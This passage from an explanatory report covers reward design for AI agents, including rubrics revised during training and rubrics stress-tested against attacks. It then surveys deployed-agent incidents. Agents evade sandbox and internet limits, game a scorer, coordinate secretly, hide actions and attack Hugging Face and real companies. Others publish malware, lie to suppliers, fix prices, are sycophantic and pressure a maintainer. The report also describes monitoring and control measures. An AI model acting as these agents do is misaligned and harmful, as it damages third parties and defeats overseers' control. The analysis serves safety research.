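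Grounded rewards have an advantage when the cause of harm is unfamiliar. Suppose the drug that becomes harmful when taken with a new food additive damages the kidneys. If the agent's reward includes kidney test results, the reward will fall when patients become ill, even if nobody has thought of the cause. The designers had to choose kidney tests in advance, but they did not have to foresee the additive.

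The agent still has to treat enough patients to detect the harm. If the combination harms one in a thousand, an agent that treats 100 people has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no harm. A group of hospitals that pooled results from 10,000 patients would expect about ten cases, which might be enough to protect later patients, but only after those ten had been harmed.

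## Rubrics revised while the agent learns

Some researchers keep written criteria but revise them as the agent's behaviour changes. They can still score an answer before anyone has acted on it, so training doesn't have to wait for real outcomes, and they don't have to think of every criterion at the start.

They give two reasons for revising. One is that a criterion stops being useful once every answer meets it, because GRPO, the algorithm in most of these studies, reinforces an answer only for beating its group. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, the answer's advantage is

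$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose a rubric has three criteria worth 2 points each. Four answers all get full marks on the first two criteria and 2, 1, 1 and 0 on the third, so their totals are 6, 5, 5 and 4. Removing the first two criteria would change the totals to 2, 1, 1 and 0 but leave the advantages the same. Once every answer also gets 2 on the third criterion, the totals are equal and the agent learns nothing more from this prompt.

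The other reason is that some faults appear only during training. Gunjal and colleagues thought useful negative criteria were hard to write in advance, but a reviser can see the faulty answers.

### New criteria at every step

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write research reports with citations. They first released this work in November 2025. Their procedure goes like this:

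1. Before training, they run a web search on each question. GPT-4.1 reads the results and writes a first set of criteria, which stay in force throughout.
2. At each training step, the agent writes several reports on the same question, doing its own searches for each.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the question, all the reports, the search results behind them and the current criteria. It adds positive criteria for strengths or facts that the rubric lacks, and negative criteria for faults.
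4. GPT-4.1-mini gives each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion, and the agent learns from the weighted total.
5. The program deletes any added criterion on which all the reports scored the same. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps only the top few.

The rubric writer therefore has information that the agent lacked when it wrote any one report. If one search found an important trial that the others missed, a new criterion can require reports to include that trial. Shao and colleagues also describe agents copying passages word for word to make their citations look accurate, and a negative criterion can discourage this copying.

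Ranking by standard deviation favours criteria that split the reports evenly. If a share $p$ of the reports meets a yes-or-no criterion, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 when half the reports meet it but only 0.33 when one in eight fails. A criterion that catches a serious fault in a single report could therefore lose its place to one that marks a trivial difference between two halves of the group. If every report has the same fault, the criterion against it has a standard deviation of zero, so the program deletes it. The criterion would have had no effect at that step, but it would have been useful later, when a report first avoided the fault.

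To measure the benefit of revision, Shao and colleagues trained another agent on only the first set of criteria. Its average over three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower than that of the agent trained with revised criteria, and the gap widened during training. Reinforcement learning raised the finished model's average over four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so most of that gain probably did not come from revision. Part of it came from the initial search. In a shorter test with fixed rubrics, the average rose from 54.7 to 56.7 when the rubrics were written using search results and to 55.6 when they were written without them. One general rubric for all questions left the average almost unchanged, at 54.8, and lowered three of the four scores.

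The rubric writer doesn't have to be more capable than the agent. DR Tulu was trained from Qwen3-8B, and when Qwen3-8B was also used as both rubric writer and judge, the average still rose by 4.4 points in 1,000 steps, compared with 5.7 with the OpenAI models.

### A rubric writer that learns

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, train the rubric writer along with the agent. Both are the same language model, with one small set of extra weights for answering and another for writing rubrics. At every training step:

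1. The agent writes several answers to a question, and the rubric writer produces several rubrics for it. The rubric writer sees only the question.
2. A judge scores every answer on every rubric.
3. Each answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics.
4. Each rubric's reward depends on how well it did its job, as described below.
5. Both sets of weights update, and the next step starts with new rubrics.

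The rubric writer keeps its learned tendency to produce the kinds of rubrics that earned high rewards, but it doesn't have to keep any written criterion from one step to the next. Four things count equally towards a rubric's reward: how widely the answers' scores spread, how much its criteria differ from one another, how closely it resembles a rubric prepared beforehand, and how much it helps the agent improve its answers. The agent revises each answer using the new rubric, and the judge measures the improvement by scoring both versions on the prepared rubric.

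Ding and colleagues trained on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 hard ones. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters earned 36.6 per cent of the available points when the rubrics were revised during training, compared with 27.8 per cent when it was trained on the fixed HealthBench rubrics. With 8 billion parameters, the figures were 42.3 and 38.3 per cent. They ran each experiment only once, and the same model served as judge in training and in testing, so part of the gain could reflect what that judge tends to score highly.

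Another part of the gain didn't require the rubric writer to learn. A frozen writer also beat the fixed rubrics, though by less than the full method. Ding and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn more easily from rubrics written by the same underlying model. Averaging over several rubrics may also have helped, since it reduces the effect of any single bad criterion.

They also tested an earlier method from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), in which a model compares answers during training and writes new criteria from the comparisons. The larger Qwen3 model scored 37.7 per cent with this method, slightly below the result with fixed rubrics. The smaller one scored only 8.0 per cent, down from 23.8 per cent before reinforcement learning began. One run on each model isn't enough to tell whether the method is unstable or the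 smaller model's run went wrong.

### Replacing only what has stopped helping

A reviser that rewrites freely can throw away criteria that still separate good answers from bad. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces a criterion only when every answer in the current group gets full marks on it. It keeps a criterion that every answer fails, since that criterion may describe something the agent has yet to learn.

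The agent, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, writes eight video scripts for each request. GPT-5.4 reads the request, the scripts, the rubric and the judge's comments, then replaces up to three of the criteria that all eight scripts have met. Each new criterion is worth as many points as the one it replaces. Before the agent learns from these scripts, the judge scores them on the new criteria.

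In one case, all eight scripts included everything the user had asked for, so the criterion that checked for those elements no longer distinguished between them. The new criterion was whether the story's events explained one another. One script, in which the ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, now scored zero because it left the supernatural events unexplained. Another kept full marks because its ending accounted for the earlier clues.

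Tian and colleagues compared criteria that reward a good quality with criteria that penalise a fault seen in the scripts. On a fixed set of twelve measures, averaged over four training runs, the results were:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 72.0 |
| Fixed rubric shared by all requests for a type of video | 72.8 |
| Replacements that reward good qualities | 74.0 |
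| Replacements that penalise observed faults | 75.8 |

Penalising faults raised scores by 3.8 points over the matching fixed rubrics and by 3.0 over the better of the two fixed baselines. GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacements and graded the final scripts, which may have favoured the revised rubrics. But five doctoral students also compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing their source. A majority preferred the revised method's script in 38 pairs and the other script in 13, and the remaining nine pairs had no majority.

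Observed faults therefore helped more here than imagined faults did in the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result fits the second reason for revising rubrics.

Dropping a criterion that everyone meets is also risky, because the agent loses its direct incentive to keep meeting it. Tian and colleagues report that later scripts still largely satisfied the old requirements. That is reassuring for scripts, where forgetting a requested character does little harm, but it would be unwise to replace a rule against a dangerous drug dose, even if the agent rarely broke it.

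### Revising the scoring as well

A new criterion may have little effect if its score is averaged with many others. Suppose a judge gives essays 0 to 10 on each of ten criteria, one of which asks for real statistics. An essay with invented figures gets 0 on that criterion and 9 on the other nine, for an average of 8.1. A plainer, honest essay gets 8 on all ten and averages 8.0, so it ranks below the essay with invented figures. Subtracting another two points from the average for invented figures would reverse the order.

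For this reason, *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revises the whole reward, including how the judge scores each criterion and how the program combines the scores. Every five training steps, a model examines recent answers and how each part of the reward scored them. If it finds a clear problem, it proposes several changes. The program then scores the same answers with the old reward and each proposed one. It adopts a change only if the change fixes the problem without disturbing the scores of good answers or removing useful differences between answers.

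They tested this on writing and role-play, again with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and averaged the grades from three judges not used in training. On writing, the model trained with the revised reward scored 57.0, slightly above the 56.5 for the better of two fixed methods. On role-play it scored 65.7, while the fixed methods scored 59.9 and 60.0, slightly below the untrained model's 60.9. Known tricks for gaining points appeared in 6.5 per cent of its writing, compared with about 14 per cent under the fixed methods.

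When Li and colleagues allowed only the criteria to change, the role-play score fell to 61.2. It was only 60.6 when they started a new run with the full method's final reward and left it unrevised. If the benefit came just from discovering better criteria, the final reward should have worked at least as well from the start. The result suggests that an agent needs different rewards at different stages. It doesn't rule out a fixed reward that does as well, because the final reward suited a late-stage agent and may have lost parts that an agent needs early in training. A designer with hindsight could try putting those parts back.

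DR Tulu's method did slightly worse than fixed rubrics in tests by Tian and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. Both groups had to adapt it to creative tasks, where the rubric writer gained nothing from searching for facts. The researchers' own method came first in each of these comparisons, so an independent test of all the methods on the same tasks would be valuable.

### What the reviser judges by

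A reviser needs a standard for deciding which criteria are good, and the spread of scores is not enough. If half the answers contain the word "however", a criterion that rewards the word splits the scores evenly but doesn't measure the quality of the answers.

Ding and colleagues tested a rubric writer with no outside standard by removing the prepared rubrics. They measured a rubric's helpfulness by how much the revised answers' scores on that same rubric rose. A rubric that rewards headings could do well on this measure, since any model can add headings. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, including two benchmarks unlike its training questions: a second medical benchmark, and one that measures how often the model follows every part of an instruction.

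| Training | HealthBench, hard questions | Second medical benchmark | Instructions followed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.8% | 45.7% | 38.8% |
| Fixed rubrics | 27.8% | 42.2% | 32.5% |
| Learned rubrics, guided by the prepared ones | 36.6% | 60.5% | 53.9% |
| Learned rubrics, with no outside standard | 34.0% | 41.7% | 34.5% |

Without an outside standard, the agent improved on questions like those it had trained on and got slightly worse at the rest. The fixed rubrics had much the same effect. Only combining a prepared standard with continual revision improved all three scores. On this evidence, revision works best when added to criteria written in advance, and somebody still has to write those criteria. Ding and colleagues also warn that an agent and a rubric writer built from the same model may reinforce each other's biases.

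People who watch the agent can also supply a standard. In the health example from Silver and Sutton's proposal, a user's complaint changed the weights on measured signals. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026) instead turns such comments into written criteria. One comment was that the agent shouldn't click a disabled button again. A language model links each part of a comment to what the agent did, groups similar cases, and writes a criterion for each group with examples of good and bad behaviour. A second model applies the criteria, and the researchers check how many of the points people raised it also finds. The best sets of criteria covered 60 to 88 per cent of those points, depending on the task.

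As the agent changes, the method keeps the existing criteria and adds new ones, much as programmers keep old tests when they add a feature. Zhu and colleagues tried this on a puzzle game in which the player can rewrite the rules. They commented on 18 games in each of three rounds, and their comments produced five criteria, then five more, then one. After each round, a model used the criteria to improve the agent's instructions. The agent's success rate rose by about 20 per cent, although it began to overthink in the third round. They changed only the instructions, without reinforcement learning, so the agent had far less opportunity to exploit the criteria than in the other studies.

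People can comment only on what they notice. The method missed a known weakness of web agents, difficulty interpreting images, because it had only a text record of what the agents did.

### Always one step late

A reviser that learns from past behaviour can't write a criterion against a fault until the fault has occurred. During training this may do little harm, because the result is some bad text that nobody has to read. DR Tulu and RARE score the current answers on the new criteria before the agent learns from those answers, so a new trick may earn no reward even the first time if the reviser spots it. With EvoRS, a trick could earn rewards for up to five steps.

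The delay matters much more when the behaviour itself does harm. If the delivery robot is destroyed in a crowd, a new criterion about crowds comes too late for that robot.

One reply is to look for the faults before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes an answer that gets full marks from a draft rubric despite a serious defect. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France might give full marks to one that also places the city in Asia. If a second model confirms that the defect is real, a third revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks, and the process repeats. After several rounds, the revised rubrics identified the better of two answers more reliably, and agents trained on them usually did better than agents trained on other model-written rubrics.

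The attacker has to write an actual answer, because most of the improvement disappeared when it only described possible defects. This result is useful to anyone who reviews a rubric by reading it and imagining what might go wrong.

Simulated attacks can catch a fault before the agent commits it, but only if the attacker can generate it and the second model can detect it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the second model's mistakes can end up in the rubric. The attacks also would not help with the drug that becomes harmful in combination with a new food additive. Every model involved would rate an answer recommending the drug as correct, because the harm comes from a change in the world that the answer's text does not show.

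The methods that revise rubrics during training have the same limitation. They compare answers, and if every answer recommends the drug, the comparison shows no difference on that point.

### Measuring progress against a moving target

Changing the rubric also changes what a score means. An agent that scores 70 per cent in both the first and fourth weeks may have improved a great deal, if its criteria became harder, or not at all. When DR Tulu's training reward rose, its results on outside tests did not always improve.

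Researchers avoid this problem by using a separate test that doesn't change, such as HealthBench or the twelve measures for scripts. These tests allow a fair comparison between training methods, but they are also criteria written in advance, so they can't measure strengths or faults that they leave out. The evidence therefore mainly shows that revising rubrics helps agents do better by standards people already had.

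*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by keeping the rubric fixed and changing how the agent learns from it. The agent writes small web applications. When an application fails a requirement, such as opening a panel after a click, a model traces the failure to the lines of code that probably caused it. If the application scored below its group's average, those lines count three times as much as unrelated ones when the agent's weights are updated. The whole method, which also includes ordinary reinforcement learning, raised the agent's pass rate on one benchmark from 26.9 to 41.3 per cent.

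This approach uses new information about how the agent fails without changing what counts as failure. It suits web applications because a user can say fairly precisely what a button should do. It wouldn't help with a fault that no requirement covers, such as an application that works perfectly but collects private data.

### Tasks that can be repeated

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks that an agent can repeat without limit. For example, it can write eight scripts for one request, and the seven worst do no damage. DR Tulu searches the live web, but looking something up barely changes it. Li and colleagues say their method might extend to agents that use tools and face delayed outcomes, but this still needs testing.

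Most of these methods need repetition to find new criteria, as well as for safety. They compare several answers to the same prompt, each starting from the same position, as if the world had been reset. An agent that has deleted a company's database can't go back and try seven other ways of handling the request. It could write eight plans and carry out only one, but a reviser comparing them would know the result of only that one and would have to judge the other seven from the plans alone.

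## Unforeseen consequences in deployed and long-running agents

A company that has released a faulty model can withdraw it, but it can't undo what the model has already told people or done to their computers. Since 2025, AI developers have published several detailed accounts of such failures. Readers can use them to compare what the developers scored or permitted beforehand with what went wrong, and to ask whether anyone had foreseen it.

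### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, a rollback that took about 24 hours.

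During training, OpenAI had rated responses on several signals, such as whether they were correct, helpful and safe, and whether they followed the Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

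A weighted sum shows how that can happen. Suppose the older signals give a frank answer 8 out of 10 and a flattering one 6, while users give them 5 and 9. If users' ratings make up a tenth of the reward, the frank answer scores higher, by 7.7 to 6.3. If they make up 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, although the underlying scores are the same.

The model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

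OpenAI could almost certainly have imagined the problem, because its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had an entire section on avoiding it. The written criterion was right, but it had no release test of its own and too little influence on training. The signal from users' reactions probably made things worse, though such reactions are closer than a written criterion to the experience that Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer at the time, not how the advice turns out. OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*).

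Real use also exposed the problem within about two days, after the tests had missed it. By then the update had reached a very large audience, as ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Restoring the old model could not reverse any decisions users had made on the updated model's advice.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and agreed that behaviour problems can block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also said that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. This was a new use of an existing product, the kind Kauffman says nobody can list, but it mainly made sycophancy, an already familiar fault, more dangerous.

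### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to find out what they could do, but it intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

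OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers had six days on site and focused on one week in July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any important removals.

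OpenAI had mistakenly given many of the agents impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board during the attack. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read a public description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way.

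Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents looking for solutions online, though it also describes their preoccupation with the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag. Many agents had met that criterion days before the attack, which did not raise their scores.

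The agents attacked because they believed that OpenAI was checking the method as well, so actually checking it might not have prevented the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 per cent of the records they examined, agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. If an agent has no acceptable way to give up, a stricter criterion can give it more to fake.

Suppose an agent gets 1 point for a correct flag and nothing for reporting that a task is impossible. Cheating then has a higher expected score than stopping, however unlikely it is to work. If an honest report earned half a point, cheating would have the higher expected score only if its chance of success were above 50%. OpenAI is now expanding its use of rewards for recognising broken tasks, asking for clarification and stopping safely. These rewards are also criteria written in advance, but they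 don't require anyone to predict which task will be broken.

The message board also made it harder to treat each run as a separate episode. Notes stayed there after the agents that wrote them had finished, so later agents started with what earlier ones had learned. Some agents took risks that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the system containing an earlier message board after heavy use by the agents made the system fail. The rebuild happened to erase the board, but agents had created a new one by 8 July.

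OpenAI could rebuild its systems and cancel stolen passwords, but it could not undo the exposure of private evaluation data that agents had copied into a public dataset. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data.

In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with the failure in July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI also had software that monitored agents' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests.

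OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation using what it learned about such behaviour. It is harder to say how well the older monitors would have done.

Few people would have predicted that hundreds of separate agents would organise themselves in this way. OpenAI thinks the habit may have carried over from training in which agents were allowed to work together. Even so, two simple restrictions, on contacting other agents and on using the internet, already covered most of what went wrong, but OpenAI had not enforced them. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and can't show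 within 30 minutes that it is false.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar problems in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. In each, Anthropic's model Claude had to find a hidden flag by breaking into a fictional company's computers. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the internet connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look.

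Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as a fictional one, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Companies can replace the passwords that Claude obtained, but the records that Opus 4.7 deleted may be harder to restore.

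Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude kept describing the real internet as simulated. Six weeks later it had revised that view. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that the internet was real, and partly to recklessness. To test this, Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

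The researchers also replayed the run in which the research model had stopped. In most replays, it continued the attack. Its good behaviour in the original run may therefore have been luck, and a developer who saw only that run would have judged the model too favourably.

As in OpenAI's case, simple checks could have prevented much of this. Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have tested every route to the internet beforehand and watched the runs as they happened. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar criticises Anthropic for taking roughly three months to detect the earliest of the three incidents. Later, in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that dated from January.

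The models' part in the incidents was harder to anticipate. Anthropic had seen milder forms of this behaviour, but it had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. Better monitoring might not have been enough. When the researchers tried their new monitors on the old records, the ones that reviewed Claude's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

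Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each task has a solution and to state what the model may and may not attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also recommends telling a model that it should not access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. If someone has left the connection open by mistake, a model that believes it has no access may conclude that the internet it can see is fake. An instruction not to use the internet still applies even if its author was wrong about the environment.

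### Shops that run for months

Most of Anthropic's incidents lasted a day or so. An agent running a business makes thousands of small decisions over a much longer period, and its earlier decisions determine how much money, stock and reliable information it has for the later ones.

Backlund and Petersson (2025), of Andon Labs, designed *Vending-Bench* to test whether agents can do this. An agent starts with \$500 and runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee of \$2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of about \$2,218 over five runs, compared with \$844 for the one person who tried it. But Claude's worst run ended with \$476, less than it started with, and every model failed in some runs.

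In one of these, the agent assumed that an order had arrived early and tried to stock the machine with products that weren't there. When that failed, it decided to close the business, which the simulation did not allow. It then treated the continuing \$2 fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. Simply waiting for the delivery would have fixed the original mistake, but the agent interpreted each new event in light of its previous conclusion and moved further from the truth. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and the point at which a model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory may not prevent them.

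Financial errors can compound in a more ordinary way. If a shop reinvests its profits and grows by 1 per cent a day, losing \$250 at the start of the year leaves it about \$9,400 poorer at the end, compared with about \$480 if it loses the same amount 65 days before the end. A single vending machine can't grow like that for long, but the example shows why an agent's first few decisions are worth checking especially carefully.

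Newer models make much more money in Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a year of running a vending business and scores only the final bank balance. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about \$8,000, compared with about \$5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, the previous leader. Opus 4.6 also promised a customer a refund that it never paid, lied to suppliers and, in a version with competing shops, agreed prices with its rivals. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise the balance. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Fable 5 justified price-fixing in a business evaluation after calling it unethical earlier.

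The bank balance accurately measures what Andon Labs asked for, but it omits a penalty for price-fixing, just as the rubrics that rewarded completeness ignored errors. Price-fixing is a well-known offence, and a designer could easily have penalised it.

Real customers exposed less predictable weaknesses in *Project Vend* (2025), in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Employees talked Claude into discounts, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. For a while, it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. The shop lost money, but the mistakes were cheap and easy to correct, partly because Anthropic had chosen a business in which little could go badly wrong.

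In a second phase later that year, newer models ran the shop with better tools and had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare. When an employee suggested agreeing in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions, the agents were enthusiastic until someone pointed out that the United States has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. A designer would be very unlikely to include onions in a list of risks, but a general rule to check the law before signing an unusual contract would have covered them.

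### A game whose rules change

A shop owner can add a rule after noticing a mistake, but an agent may also have to notice for itself that conditions have changed. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests this with WildGrid, a game played on a square grid. The agent has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door, usually within 200 steps, but can see only the 5-by-5 area around it.

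Some of what the agent sees is wrong, some of its moves fail, and hazards spread across the grid. Every 25 steps, the game can change how reliable actions are and how much energy they use. Every 50 steps it moves the agent to another square, and every 100 steps it changes the agent's own abilities, for example by making it slip more often. The researchers ran five language models on 50 games at each of three sizes, with the following success rates:

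| Model | 6 × 6 grid | 8 × 8 grid | 10 × 10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

No model won more than half its games at any size. With 50 games, a success rate near 50 per cent is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, so most of the differences between the four stronger models could be due to chance.

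Winning was also an incomplete measure, because agents with similar success rates could do very different amounts of damage along the way. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka recorded the agents' steps and penalties but did not tell them to minimise either. On the largest grid, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini won at similar rates. In the games they won, GPT-5.2 averaged 85 steps and a score of −28.3, while GPT-5 mini averaged 42 steps and a score of −2.2.

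The researchers conclude that there is a large gap between solving a task and coping with realistic conditions. That is plausible, but their main results don't include success rates for the same games without the changes, so those results can't show how large the gap is. They tested some changes separately, but with only five games per setting, so a single win changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. For example, GPT-5.2 won nearly all its games when the game moved it every ten steps, which could mean that disruption helps it explore or that it was lucky.

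The test also provides little evidence about unknown kinds of event, because the researchers chose every type of change beforehand. Each game started afresh, so nothing an agent did could harm it in the next one. The four stronger models won in an average of 85 steps or fewer, so many of their wins came before the agent's abilities changed. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

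### How often agents fail like this

Companies published most of these accounts because something had gone wrong, so the accounts can't show how common such failures are. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic looked for unreported failures in roughly 481 million records from tests and training, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. They involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million.

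This is reassuring about the total number of incidents, provided the search was thorough (an earlier one had missed an incident). But it does not show how likely an agent is to cause harm when it has the opportunity, because most of the 481 million runs never put a model in a comparable situation. When Anthropic recreated the main features of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time.

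The Hugging Face incident had a similar pattern. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the message board. But Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active there while the attack was growing quickly joined it.

An average over ordinary runs can hide a serious fault. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in a million runs, and the agent does harm in 80 per cent of such situations. A developer who tests 10,000 ordinary runs has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the situation. Over 500 million runs, it would arise about 500 times and lead to harm about 400 times.

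All the cybersecurity incidents happened without the safeguards that companies add to their public products. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce its models' tendency to break into the surrounding systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Ordinary users are probably much safer than the incidents suggest, at least from this kind of behaviour.

Configuration errors cannot explain every incident. In a separate test in July, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented people to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The attempt failed. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays,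 compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

Replays like these measure a rare fault well because they put the model directly into the relevant situation, but their designers have to know which situation to recreate. Anthropic built its simulations after the incidents had shown it what to include. It has since added similar simulations to its pre-release tests, but it expects that other gaps remain.

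## What can and cannot be specified in advance

A criterion can cover an event its author never imagined. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke rules that OpenAI had already set. How well a criterion covers such events depends on the kind of criterion and on what makes the world difficult.

The designer of a delivery robot might write four kinds of criteria. An outcome checklist adds or subtracts points for particular results, such as leaving a parcel at the right door or knocking over a pedestrian. A general objective, such as delivering as many parcels as possible over the robot's working life, names no particular events. A constraint forbids something, such as entering a crowd, whatever the reward. A procedure for revision sets out who will examine the robot's behaviour, how often, and what they may change. She can write this procedure in advance too, although she can't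 yet know what changes it will lead to.

| Property of the world | Outcome checklist | General objective | Constraint | Procedure for revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages differ | Works if it scores whole runs | Expected wealth misleads; long-run growth works if the agent knows the odds | Works if it applies to every run, not just on average | Works, but one run may reveal little about the odds |
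| Some steps are permanent | Works for listed dangers that the agent can predict | Works if the agent already knows the risks | Works if the agent recognises the forbidden step in time | Fails for the first mistake |
| Outcomes appear that nobody has listed | Fails | Works if it measures the harm or benefit | Fails if it names only known dangers; a general one may work | Works if people notice the problem while they can still undo it |

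The claim that agents cannot rely on criteria written in advance is right when the criteria are a checklist and the world produces outcomes that are not on it. A difference between time averages and ensemble averages does not support the claim, and neither does the fact that some steps cannot be undone.

### A criterion for the coin toss

A designer who knows the odds of the repeated coin toss can set the criterion "maximise the long-run growth rate" before the first round. For the original coin, that means staking a quarter of current wealth on each toss.

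The same criterion still works if the coin changes. Suppose heads now adds 80 per cent of the stake and tails still takes away 40 per cent. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by

$$(1+0.8F)(1-0.4F)=1+0.4F-0.32F^2,$$

which is largest at a stake $F$ of 62.5 per cent. A designer who had written "stake a quarter" would need to revise the rule, while one who had written down the objective would only need to tell the agent the new odds.

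An agent that doesn't know the odds may follow the growth criterion badly. Baumann and colleagues note that researchers have tried the learned alternatives only in fairly simple environments. Delaying the choice of criterion would not solve this, because it is a problem of learning.

### An incomplete reward in a world without surprises

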